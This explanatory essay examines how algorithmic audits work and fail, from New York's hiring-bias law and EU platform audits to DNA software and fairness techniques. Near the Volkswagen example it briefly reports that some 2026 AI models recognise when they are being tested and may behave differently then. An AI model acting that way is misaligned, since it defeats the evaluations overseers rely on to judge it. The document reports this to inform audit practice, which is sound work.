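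One week is a short time to measure a change in taste. Every participant also had their adverts swapped, so there was no comparison group that kept its own adverts in the second week. The method would still suit a hiring tool. The chain could ask recruiters to judge the same stored applications with true scores, altered scores or no scores, and measure how far each version changed the shortlist.

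### Starting from what users do

An auditor can only design a realistic test after finding out how people use the system. Harvey and colleagues call an audit designed this way a *contextual audit*. They tried it on motion capture, which infers the position of a person's skeleton from markers on a tight suit. They spent a day training with practitioners at New York University, interviewed them, and followed the studio's own routine as well as the manual.

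The practitioners carefully placed the markers and calibrated the cameras, then trusted the measurements unless something looked wrong on the screen, such as a stretched neck or a twisted limb. Their routine depended on the assumption that correct placement and calibration would produce valid measurements for any body. Since designers had built such systems largely on data from thin men, the researchers decided to test this assumption across body size, sex and time.

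The researchers measured 24 people with both the cameras and a tape measure, and measured 12 of them again about a month later. Nobody can see the exact length of a bone in a living person, so they treated neither method as the truth and looked for differences between the two. The relationship between the methods was mostly stable, but their measurements differed more in shoulder width for people with narrower shoulders and in height for taller people. The researchers call these results exploratory because there were so few participants.

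The researchers also placed the markers themselves and expected to make larger errors than the experts, so part of any disagreement could reflect the auditors' own lack of skill. The same problem would arise if an auditor stood in for a recruiter or a doctor. Observing real users is a good way to design the test, but those users also need to take part in it.

### Is human behaviour too variable to audit?

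Judges differ from one another and change their habits before elections, which can make it hard for an auditor to say anything lasting about them. Social scientists have faced the same difficulty for decades in audit studies, whose history Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) discuss in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*. A researcher who sends matched applications to hundreds of employers does not need to predict what any one of them will do. Random assignment spreads the employers' moods and habits across both groups of applications, and the remaining difference in average response is evidence of discrimination.

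The same approach can work in a courtroom. Lam and colleagues thought it obviously unethical and impractical for journalists to make judges rule with a range of different algorithms, but withholding a score is easier to justify. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers gave a judge risk scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases, so they could compare decisions made with and without the tool. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes this as the first real-world field experiment of its kind. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes that the trial had no condition in which the tool decided alone, so it doesn't directly show what would happen in that case.

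Researchers have now run field experiments in other professions, including college admissions (*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, 2026), and many more in medicine. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) cites a survey of 41 randomised trials of AI in healthcare that criticised the trials for systematically failing to follow reporting standards. Poor reporting makes the results harder to reuse, because another hospital needs to know how staff in the trial received and used the predictions.

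How well a finding applies elsewhere depends on what caused it. Stevenson and Doleac expect judges elsewhere to share Virginia's reluctance to jail young people, because the attitude is widespread. The 4-point effect is less likely to hold in another state, because it depends on Virginia's tool, sentencing rules and judges. Variation between offices is also worth reporting. If an auditor tests five of a chain's regional offices and finds that recruiters catch between 30% and 80% of planted mistakes, the average is a poor predictor of the rate at a sixth office. That office would have to test its own recruiters, and repeat the test when the staff or their incentives change.

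## How do organisations and audit rules limit what an audit finds?

An auditor can plant mistakes among a recruiter's applications only if the employer agrees. Almost every audit has limits of this kind, and they can affect the findings even if the auditor is competent and honest. The supermarket chain asked its audit firm about the tool's scores, so the firm didn't look at the interviews. The provider didn't share its training data, so the firm couldn't look there for the cause of the gap between men and women. If the firm fails the tool, it may not get next year's contract, and nothing obliges the chain to act on a bad report.

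### Checking the controls or checking the work

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a more general limit in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, audits in Britain spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could rarely judge surgery or teaching themselves, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for managing its quality. Power called this the "control of control". An organisation can satisfy such an audit by setting up an office that produces the right documents while everyone else works as before, which Power called decoupling. The opposite risk is colonisation, where staff change their work to suit the audit, for example by spending time on records instead of on patients.

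Suppose the supermarket requires a recruiter to review every rejection. An auditor samples 60 rejections and finds a recruiter's approval on all of them. If 5% of all rejections lacked an approval, the chance that all 60 in the sample would have one is 0.95⁶⁰, about 4.6%, so this is good evidence that recruiters follow the policy. But Recruiter C, who approved every recommendation and caught none of the planted mistakes, would also pass this check.

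Process checks are useful because they scale. A financial auditor can't recheck every payment a large company makes, and nobody can examine every recommendation on a video site. Process checks also help when systems keep changing. Auditors may learn little about the June version of a tool from a fairness test of the March version, but evidence that the provider tests every version before release is relevant to future versions too.

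But that evidence is only as good as the provider's tests. An auditor can check them by rerunning a few and comparing the results, which accountants call re-performance. Power's argument is mainly an interpretation of how auditing developed, so we can't learn from it how often a good set of controls hides bad work. It still gives readers of an audit report a reason to check whether the auditor examined any results.

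### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

The best evidence on how payment affects audits comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

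The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from payment and how much from the repeat measurements. Repeat measurements are harder with AI systems because the provider of a hosted model may change or withdraw it before a second auditor can check the first test.

Most AI audit rules let the audited company choose and pay its auditor but restrict the relationship in other ways. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, makes the largest platforms pay for their own annual audits. It forbids fees that depend on the result and bars an audit firm from serving the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but a firm that wants its contract renewed still has a reason to please the client.

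Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024), in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, warned that traditional audit firms would standardise algorithmic audits to fit their existing methods, and that subcontracting and tight deadlines would dilute more ambitious techniques from research.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from July 2023, was an early test of compulsory AI audits. An employer may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

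The city's rules require the auditor of a tool that selects candidates to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool scores candidates instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The rules don't require the auditor to test for differences by age or disability, or to examine interviews and other later stages. They also set no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might face a discrimination claim under another.

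The median can be a poor guide to who gets an interview. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job, and the employer interviews only the 100 people with the highest scores:

| | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 260 of 500 (52%) | 240 of 500 (48%) | 0.92 |
| Score in the top 100 | 65 of 500 (13%) | 35 of 500 (7%) | 0.54 |

The employer would publish the 0.92. The auditor would have followed the rules exactly, and job seekers would learn nothing about the 0.54.

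Few employers publish audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices from 13.

The other employers may have been complying with the law. Some may not use such tools, and the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats a score as one of several equal factors can lawfully decide that it needs no audit. Since outsiders can't see how an employer weighs a score, they can't distinguish a lawful decision from evasion. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

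Nearly all the audits the researchers found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but employers with worse results also had reasons to stop using the tool, decide it was out of scope or leave the audit unpublished. The fine for a missing audit starts at $500 and can reach $1,500 for each later violation, while a discrimination case could cost far more.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later assembled a larger collection of 116 public audits. This helps researchers compare how auditors work, but the collection has the same gap, because it contains only the audits that employers or providers chose to publish. Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026), in *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, cite research on the law's audits to make the point that an audit can meet every requirement and still assess bias incompletely.

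Enforcement was weak as well. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city department responsible for enforcing the law. The department mostly waited for complaints and had received only two. Candidates who don't know that software scored their application have little reason to complain, so the number of complaints was unlikely to reflect how many employers were breaking the law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, three-quarters of the calls didn't reach the right department. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

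By September 2026, campaigners were citing the law as a warning. The law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

### The first platform audits in Europe

The Digital Services Act leaves auditors much more freedom than New York does. It sets out what platforms must do but gives no specific thresholds for how much evidence an auditor needs. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines how auditors used that freedom. Using four of the first audit reports, published in late 2024, it compares how the audit firms EY and KPMG checked three of the Act's requirements.

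| Requirement | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the settings | Checked that the settings were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the system |
| No personalised adverts for users known to be under 18 | Reported checking how YouTube identifies minors, but gave no method or accuracy figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an ongoing European Commission case |
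| No adverts targeted with sensitive data, such as health | Checked that advertisers could not choose such data | Relied on a contract making others responsible for the data | Tested that the system blocked forbidden keywords |

EY tested results on YouTube by comparing recommendations. On Facebook and Instagram, it confirmed that a control existed, but a control can be easy to reach and still make little difference. Even for YouTube, EY didn't report how large the effect was.

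The checks on adverts had a similar weakness. A system that blocks the word "diabetes" may still let an advertiser reach people who read about insulin. For Facebook and Instagram, EY noted that the "data controller" (the party that decides how personal data are used) was contractually responsible for the data in a campaign. The contract establishes who is to blame for a violation, but an auditor would still need other evidence that none occurred.

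Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, shows no adverts to users it identifies as minors. But a 12-year-old who enters an adult's birth year counts as an adult. The Act forbids personalised adverts only when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, and it doesn't oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out. EY may therefore have read the law fairly when it accepted the ages users gave, but this meant it couldn't find out how many children saw personalised adverts.

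KPMG audited TikTok for the period from August 2023 to June 2024, but couldn't confirm that the settings had worked throughout because it didn't have enough evidence about every change to the recommender system. Solarova and colleagues found that TikTok received unfavourable conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while other platforms received favourable ones despite comparable difficulties. If regulators and journalists count an admitted gap against the company, auditors have a reason not to disclose what they couldn't check.

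This pattern rests on only four reports, and KPMG wrote just one of them. The researchers saw only the public versions, so the confidential parts may contain the missing methods and accuracy figures. They recommend testing platforms with simulated users, which is their own field of research. An auditor could create accounts that behave like teenagers' accounts and record which adverts appear. Such tests don't depend on the platform's description of itself, which can be wrong. In one earlier study, TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. But the results of these tests can depend on how the auditor sets up the accounts and how long each session lasts.

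### DNA software that could meet the standard

A more detailed standard doesn't necessarily solve these problems. American crime laboratories use software called STRmix to analyse DNA samples that may contain material from several people. The program calculates a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the sample with how probable it is if the suspect did not. A laboratory has to test such software before using it in criminal cases, and a 2020 standard called ASB 018 describes what these tests should cover.

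Jin and colleagues treated the tests as audits and compared five reports from four laboratories, written between 2016 and 2024, with the standard. All five could count as compliant under a generous reading of the standard's requirements, but they fell short of its aims.

The largest gap concerned the people who use the software. An analyst has to estimate how many people contributed to a sample, and a wrong estimate can change the result. In one New York City audit, the estimate was too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and in several such cases the software failed to detect a true contributor. Yet the Palm Beach and Maryland laboratories tested the software with the true number of contributors, which an analyst with a real crime sample doesn't know. The New York audit used estimates, but it claimed without testing that a trained analyst would notice and correct certain errors.

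The reports were also vague about what would count as failure. Maryland's report gave false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 1.3% and 16%, respectively, and concluded that the software had performed "as expected", although it hadn't stated beforehand what rates would be acceptable. None of the five reports used the errors it found to specify which kinds of DNA sample the laboratory shouldn't analyse with the software, although establishing such limits is a main purpose of the standard.

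Jin and colleagues trace these gaps to the standard's wording. The standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy and to "consider" the effect of a wrong estimate, and a laboratory can do either with very little testing. It also lists the software's performance and the analyst's inputs as separate requirements, so a laboratory can satisfy both without measuring how often analysts and software together get the answer wrong. The standard also doesn't say who must do the tests, and at least two reports contained signs that the software's developer had done some of the work.

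The consequences can be serious for defendants. In *U.S. v. Ortiz*, a court excluded the software's results because the sample fell outside the range the laboratory had tested, which shows that a clear limit can protect people. In *U.S. v. Anderson*, the court counted compliance with standards as a reason to admit the evidence.

The study shows what the standard permits, but not how laboratories usually behave. Only one of the five reports included a claim of compliance with ASB 018, and three were older than the standard. The five came from a voluntary public database, while about 90 American laboratories use STRmix. Two of the researchers often testify as experts in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge of laboratory practice but also a professional stake in the dispute.

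### Preparing for a known test

When audit rules are vague, an auditor can choose an easy test. Precise rules like New York's prevent this, but the audited company then knows exactly what to prepare for.

Suppose an earlier version of the tool in the New York example put 290 men and 210 women above the median, an impact ratio of 0.72. The provider then changes how the tool scores part-time work, which mostly affects people near the middle. Thirty women move from just below the median to just above it, and 30 men move the other way. The published ratio rises to 0.92, but the 100 highest scorers are the same people, so women are no more likely to get an interview. The provider may have kept adjusting the tool until the published ratio improved, without intending to deceive anyone.

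In the best-known deliberate case, Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers uncovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road, where the software didn't detect a test.

Some AI models released in 2026 can recognise when they are being tested, so their test results may not reflect how they normally behave.

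Organisations can adapt to a rule's scope as well as to its test. A New York employer could tell its recruiters to treat the tool's score as one of several equal factors, then conclude that the law no longer applies. That may be a sensible change if recruiters give the score less weight, but if they keep following it, the employer has avoided the audit without changing its decisions. The influence measure that Green and Chen used for risk scores could distinguish the two cases, but an employer that has declared itself out of scope has no auditor to calculate it.

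An auditor can make a test harder to prepare for by using new cases each time, checking several cutoffs or sampling records from ordinary use. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, favours sampling a model when it doesn't appear to be under observation. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist who leads the AI research organisation Transluce, objects that random samples of everyday use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Surprise tests also make it harder to compare one year's result with the next. Auditors can reduce this problem by keeping some questions, replacing the rest and checking whether the system does much better on the questions its provider could have seen.

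### Outside auditors for frontier developers

In 2026, *frontier* developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, began making commitments about outside audits. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes several competing proposals. Some would require independent audits of particular uses, and some would have approved organisations certify models against specific claims. Others would set up a government body to assess systems before release, or place outside evaluators inside the companies.

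Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed the last of these in September 2026. He wrote that evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable.

Placing evaluators inside companies would solve many access problems but could make them less independent. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to talk to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he added that people who share an office and go to staff drinks find it harder to criticise their new friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture" and expected decisions about what to remove to be political and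 commercial. Moving evaluators between companies every few months might help, but each new evaluator would have to learn how the company works.

Later that month, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). It has fewer than 400 words and asks for "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats (New Vision, *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, 2026). The accord is voluntary but leaves open the possibility of making the commitments law later.

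News reports differ on what auditors will assess under the accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) says an "independent external auditor" will assess whether the company's controls are working. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) says auditors will assess whether AI systems are working as their designers intended. An auditor assessing controls could confirm that a company reviews every safety test before release without finding out whether the tests detect dangerous behaviour. A system that works as intended may still be harmful if the designers' intentions were poor or they failed to consider how people would use it.

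The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the six companies agreed to the following dates, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Due by | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch for safety problems in its models, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
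| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for the controls, and try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

The companies have therefore agreed to hire their auditors at least a month before the companies' own standards for the controls are due. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards stricter, but would then be judging the company against rules the auditor had helped write. The agreement also sets no deadline for finishing the audits. The developers may release new models in the meantime, so the first reports could describe models that most customers no longer use.

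## Does fairness come from a technique or from many design choices?

If a hiring tool fails a bias audit, its provider will probably look for a technique to fix it. Researchers have published hundreds, in three families. *Pre-processing* methods change the training data, for example by giving more weight to records from an under-represented group. *In-processing* methods change how the model learns. *Post-processing* methods change its outputs, usually by setting a different cutoff for each group. There is a general argument that no such technique is enough:

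1. People judge fairness, transparency and robustness by what a system does in use.
2. What a system does in use depends on many choices about data, model and validation.
3. No technique corrects all of these choices or works regardless of how people made them.
4. Therefore, no technique secures any of these properties alone.

The conclusion allows for techniques that help a great deal. The second premise is close to trivial unless the choices have large effects, and a good enough technique could refute the third. There is good evidence on both premises in the case of fairness.

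### Choosing what to predict

Many American health systems have programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated nurse. They often choose these patients using commercial software that scores everyone's future need for care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) examined one widely used product, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score.

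The software did not use race. Its developer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost. That choice seems reasonable at first, because insurers record costs carefully and sick people usually cost more. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' illness.

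The outcome that a model learns to predict is called its *label*. An auditor who accepted cost as the label would probably have passed the software. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, later costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so the same score meant roughly the same cost for both groups.

To measure the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model, but that matters less if the programme is meant for sick people.

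The researchers also ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the original cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, so the retrained models are a better guide to what a developer could achieve.

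Counts of recorded illnesses can miss undiagnosed illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. But the researchers found the same pattern in laboratory results and blood pressure. If doctors had missed more illnesses in Black patients, the true gap would be even larger.

### Policy decisions in a child-welfare tool

Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The tool estimates the chance that the county will place a child in foster care within two years, and converts this into a score from 1 to 20. In *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a campaigning organisation, audited a version that the county was using in 2021. The county supplied the ACLU with data and the model's weights.

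The model scores each child separately, but staff see only the highest score in the household or a single label for the whole family. Under the rule the auditors tested, a family is labeled "high-risk" if anyone scores at least 18 and at least one child is under 16. The county then investigates unless a supervisor overrides the label. Suppose a report concerns a five-year-old who scores 5 and whose siblings score 10 and 18. The family is labeled high-risk because of the sibling who scored 18, whom the report may not have mentioned.

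This rule has a large effect. Each score covers about 5% of children, so about 15% of children score 18 or more. If three siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one scored that high would be 1 − 0.85³, or about 39%. Siblings' scores are related, so the real figure is lower, but still more than 15%.

The rule also widened racial disparities. The auditors found that Black and non-Black families received most individual child scores at similar rates. Under the household rule, the tool labeled 33% of Black households high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. Household size did not explain the difference. The developers had mostly reported the tool's accuracy for individual children, although staff used it on households. The ACLU found that the tool often looked best when measured on individual children.

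The choice of variables mattered too. The tool used records of whether anyone in the household had *ever* been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A family cannot change such a record. At least one of the benefits variables applied to 97% of Black households and 80% of other households. When the auditors retrained the model without these "ever-in" variables, its AUC fell only from 0.739 to 0.737.

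Removing the "ever-in" variables would not have made the tool fair, however. Among reports that involved five or more people, the tool recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others. Without the variables, that gap of 17.4 percentage points fell to 15.6.

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review. According to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the reviewers found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives. But the model was about as accurate without a family's old probation records, so accuracy could hardly settle whether to use them. That was a policy decision, and it is not clear that the people it affected had much say in it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026), a critical reading of the official documents, lists the outside stakeholders named in the county's process evaluation.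 The list includes agency staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge, but not the parents whom the tool would score.

The county did not comment on the audit before publication, and it had already replaced the version the auditors studied. To the auditors' knowledge, several of the same design choices still shaped the newer version in 2023.

### Thousands of models and 28 ways to test each one

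These two cases are useful examples, but critics may have picked them because the effects were large. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2024) measured the effects of many choices at once using *multiverse analysis*, a method from psychology in which researchers list the decisions in an analysis, run every combination of the options and look at how much the result varies.

The task was to use census data to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance. The researchers varied nine decisions, each with two to five options, for a total of 61,440 combinations. The decisions included which variables to leave out, whether to drop small racial groups from the training data, how to group ages and incomes, which type of model to use and where to set the cutoff.

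They measured fairness by the *equalised odds difference*, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true-positive rate or the false-positive rate. It runs from 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap). The 61,440 scores covered that whole range and were only weakly related to accuracy, so a developer who chose a model for its accuracy could have ended up with almost any fairness score.

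| Decision | Share of the variation in fairness |
|---|---|
| How to divide the data into training and test sets | 37.5% |
| The combination of that division and the cutoff | 31.3% |
| Where to set the cutoff | 8.1% |
| Next most influential decision or combination | 0.8% |

The division of the data mattered most, which few developers would expect. The type of model, which might seem the most important technical decision, did not have one of the ten largest effects by itself. The second row of the table shows that the best cutoff depended on other design choices. A cutoff based on the most extreme 10% of scores produced the least fair models under one way of dividing the data but, on average, the fairest models under the others.

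Simson and colleagues then kept each model fixed and varied only the test. They compared either all racial groups with each other or just the majority group with everyone else, kept or dropped small groups, and used either the full test data or one of six subsets, such as only Los Angeles or only US citizens. This gave 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways of testing the same model. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 across these tests. One fairly typical model scored 0.638 in the standard test and a perfect 0 in another. The researchers warn that a company could engage in "fairness hacking" by choosing the test that makes a discriminatory model look fair.

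Some of this variation is probably noise. The two smallest racial groups made up only 0.33% of the training data, and the measure depends on the largest gap between any two groups, so a handful of people can determine the score. This may also partly explain why the way the data was divided mattered so much. Repeating the analysis with five random seeds gave similar results, but each repetition had the same small groups. Ferrara proposes calculating the smallest disparity the data could reveal for each group, so that an auditor can report when a group is too small to judge.

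Simson and colleagues do not claim that the same decisions would matter most elsewhere. But other studies have also found that the choice of test data can make a method look better than it is. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at why earlier researchers had reported good results from using language models to make fairer predictions. Those researchers had tested on artificially balanced data, with equal numbers from each group and outcome. This balancing improved the fairness results by at least 36% compared with realistic data.

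### Why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides

ProPublica's complaint about COMPAS's false-positive rates and the developer's defence of the tool's calibration were both correct, so a better test would not have settled the argument. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true.

Suppose a tool labels defendants from two groups as high-risk or low-risk. In both groups, 60% of high-risk defendants and 20% of low-risk defendants reoffend, so the tool is calibrated. The groups differ only in how many people reoffend overall.

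| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Defendants who reoffend | 40 | 30 |
| High-risk defendants who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
| Low-risk defendants who reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
| False-positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |
| True-positive rate | 30 of 40 (75%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

Among defendants who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as those in group B. The developer could equalise these false-positive rates by moving the cutoff for one group, but then "high-risk" would no longer mean the same thing for both groups.

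*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a proof that this conflict is unavoidable. If a tool is calibrated, the risk scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who reoffend. Let *p* be the share who reoffend, *x* the average score of those who don't, and *y* the average score of those who do. Then:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which is the same as (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

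Treating both kinds of defendant equally would require *x* and *y* to be the same in each group. If *p* differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when the tool predicts perfectly (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). Real tools make errors, so they can meet both standards only if the groups reoffend at the same rate.

This is the clearest support for the third premise, because no future technique can get around it. Someone has to decide which standard matters more. A defendant who would not reoffend has good reason to care about false positives, while a judge who reads the score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. The measured rates of reoffending also depend on which data people choose. If courts count rearrests, and the police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, part of the measured difference between the groups comes from policing.

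### The best case for a single technique

The strongest evidence against the third premise is in Cruz and Hardt's *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023). They tested one of the simplest techniques, taking the most accurate model available and setting a separate cutoff for each group so that error rates are equal.

The supermarket's hiring tool, for example, let through a smaller share of qualified women than of qualified men. Suppose the chain lowers the cutoff for women from 70 to 66, which adds 16 qualified women and four unqualified ones. The tool now lets through 96 of the 160 qualified women (60%) and 24 of the 240 unqualified ones (10%), the same rates as for men. The impact ratio rises from 0.83 to 1, and 80% of the women let through are qualified, as before. The conflict in the COMPAS case doesn't arise here, because 40% of the applicants in each group are qualified.

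Many researchers had assumed that more sophisticated methods would do better than cutoff adjustment. Cruz and Hardt argue that earlier comparisons were unfair because they often required cutoff adjustment to make error rates exactly equal while allowing other methods some inequality, and because the methods were built on models of different quality. To correct for the second problem, Cruz and Hardt reset each competing model's cutoffs to make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call *unprocessing*, showed how good the model's underlying scores were.

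They then trained 11,000 models on six datasets, using 20 combinations of ordinary models and fairness methods. Whatever level of equality they required, the most accurate model matched or beat all the others once its cutoffs were adjusted. One competing method also took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary model it was based on. Theory had already suggested this result about cutoffs, because adjusting them is a nearly optimal way to equalise error rates when a model's scores are nearly optimal.

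This refutes the common assumption that a developer who wants fairness has to build it into every stage of training. For equal error rates on good tabular data, the modelling stage may need only one simple technique. But the study doesn't show that the technique works regardless of the other choices, because Cruz and Hardt took the data, the labels and the criterion as given. They acknowledge that they offer no new argument about whether anyone should equalise error rates. They also left out the COMPAS dataset because other researchers had found serious problems with how it was collected.

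In the supermarket example, recruiters decided who was qualified. Suppose they had overlooked 40 qualified women, none of whom the tool invited. The new cutoff would still produce equal rates according to the recruiters' judgments, but the tool would invite only 96 of 200 qualified women, or 48%. Equal error rates would not have fixed the healthcare software either, if its developer had measured errors in predicting cost.

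The technique also requires choices, such as which groups to equalise. When Cruz and Hardt predicted income with the four largest racial groups, the error rates of the most accurate model differed by up to 0.38. With only the two largest groups, the figure was 0.16. The deployer also has to know each person's group, which the Barcelona records did not always show. The law rules out the technique in some settings. For example, the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests for different races or sexes.

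The third premise therefore holds, but a few of the many design choices may have most of the effect on fairness. In Simson and colleagues' study, two of the nine decisions accounted for about 77% of the variation in fairness, and in the healthcare software, changing one label almost doubled the share of Black patients. However, the most influential choices differ from one system to the next, and developers may not know in advance which ones they are.

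### What comparisons in 2026 found

Newer studies partly support Cruz and Hardt. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared fairness methods on synthetic data, which organisations can share instead of real records to protect people's privacy. Post-processing gave the best balance of fairness and accuracy. However, the results depended on the software that generated the data, and models using data from one generator lost too much accuracy for any fairness method to make up.

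Cruz and Hardt's results for tables may not apply to images, which they did not test. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that no method was best on every dataset, and that carefully tuned ordinary training could match or beat methods designed to reduce bias. Randomly altering the training images improved both fairness and accuracy on several datasets, although that technique was not designed to reduce bias.

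*FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) reports the least encouraging results. It applied 12 fairness methods to models that predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. Single methods reduced the equalised odds difference in only 22.3% of attempts, and on average the difference rose by 0.07. Combinations of methods reduced it in 26.2% of attempts, but the average rise was larger, at 0.16. The same methods generally helped on artificial data that the researchers built to contain the kind of bias each method was designed to correct.

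Choosing a different type of model sometimes mattered more than applying a fairness method. The three most accurate types, all of which combine many decision trees, were almost equally accurate before anyone applied one:

| Type of model | AUC | Equalised odds difference |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.826 | 0.360 |
| XGBoost | 0.824 | 0.500 |
| Random forest | 0.824 | 0.063 |

In Simson and colleagues' study, by contrast, the type of model had little effect on its own. Here too, small groups make the fairness scores imprecise. The test data included 679 Black patients, and if strokes were equally common in every group, only about 50 Black women had one.

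A likely reason these results differ from Cruz and Hardt's is that Cruz and Hardt's training and test data came from the same survey. Souligne and colleagues trained on patients from some states and tested on patients from other states in later years. The stroke rate was 7.1% in the training data and 14.8% in the test data. A cutoff that equalises error rates in one population may not do so in another.

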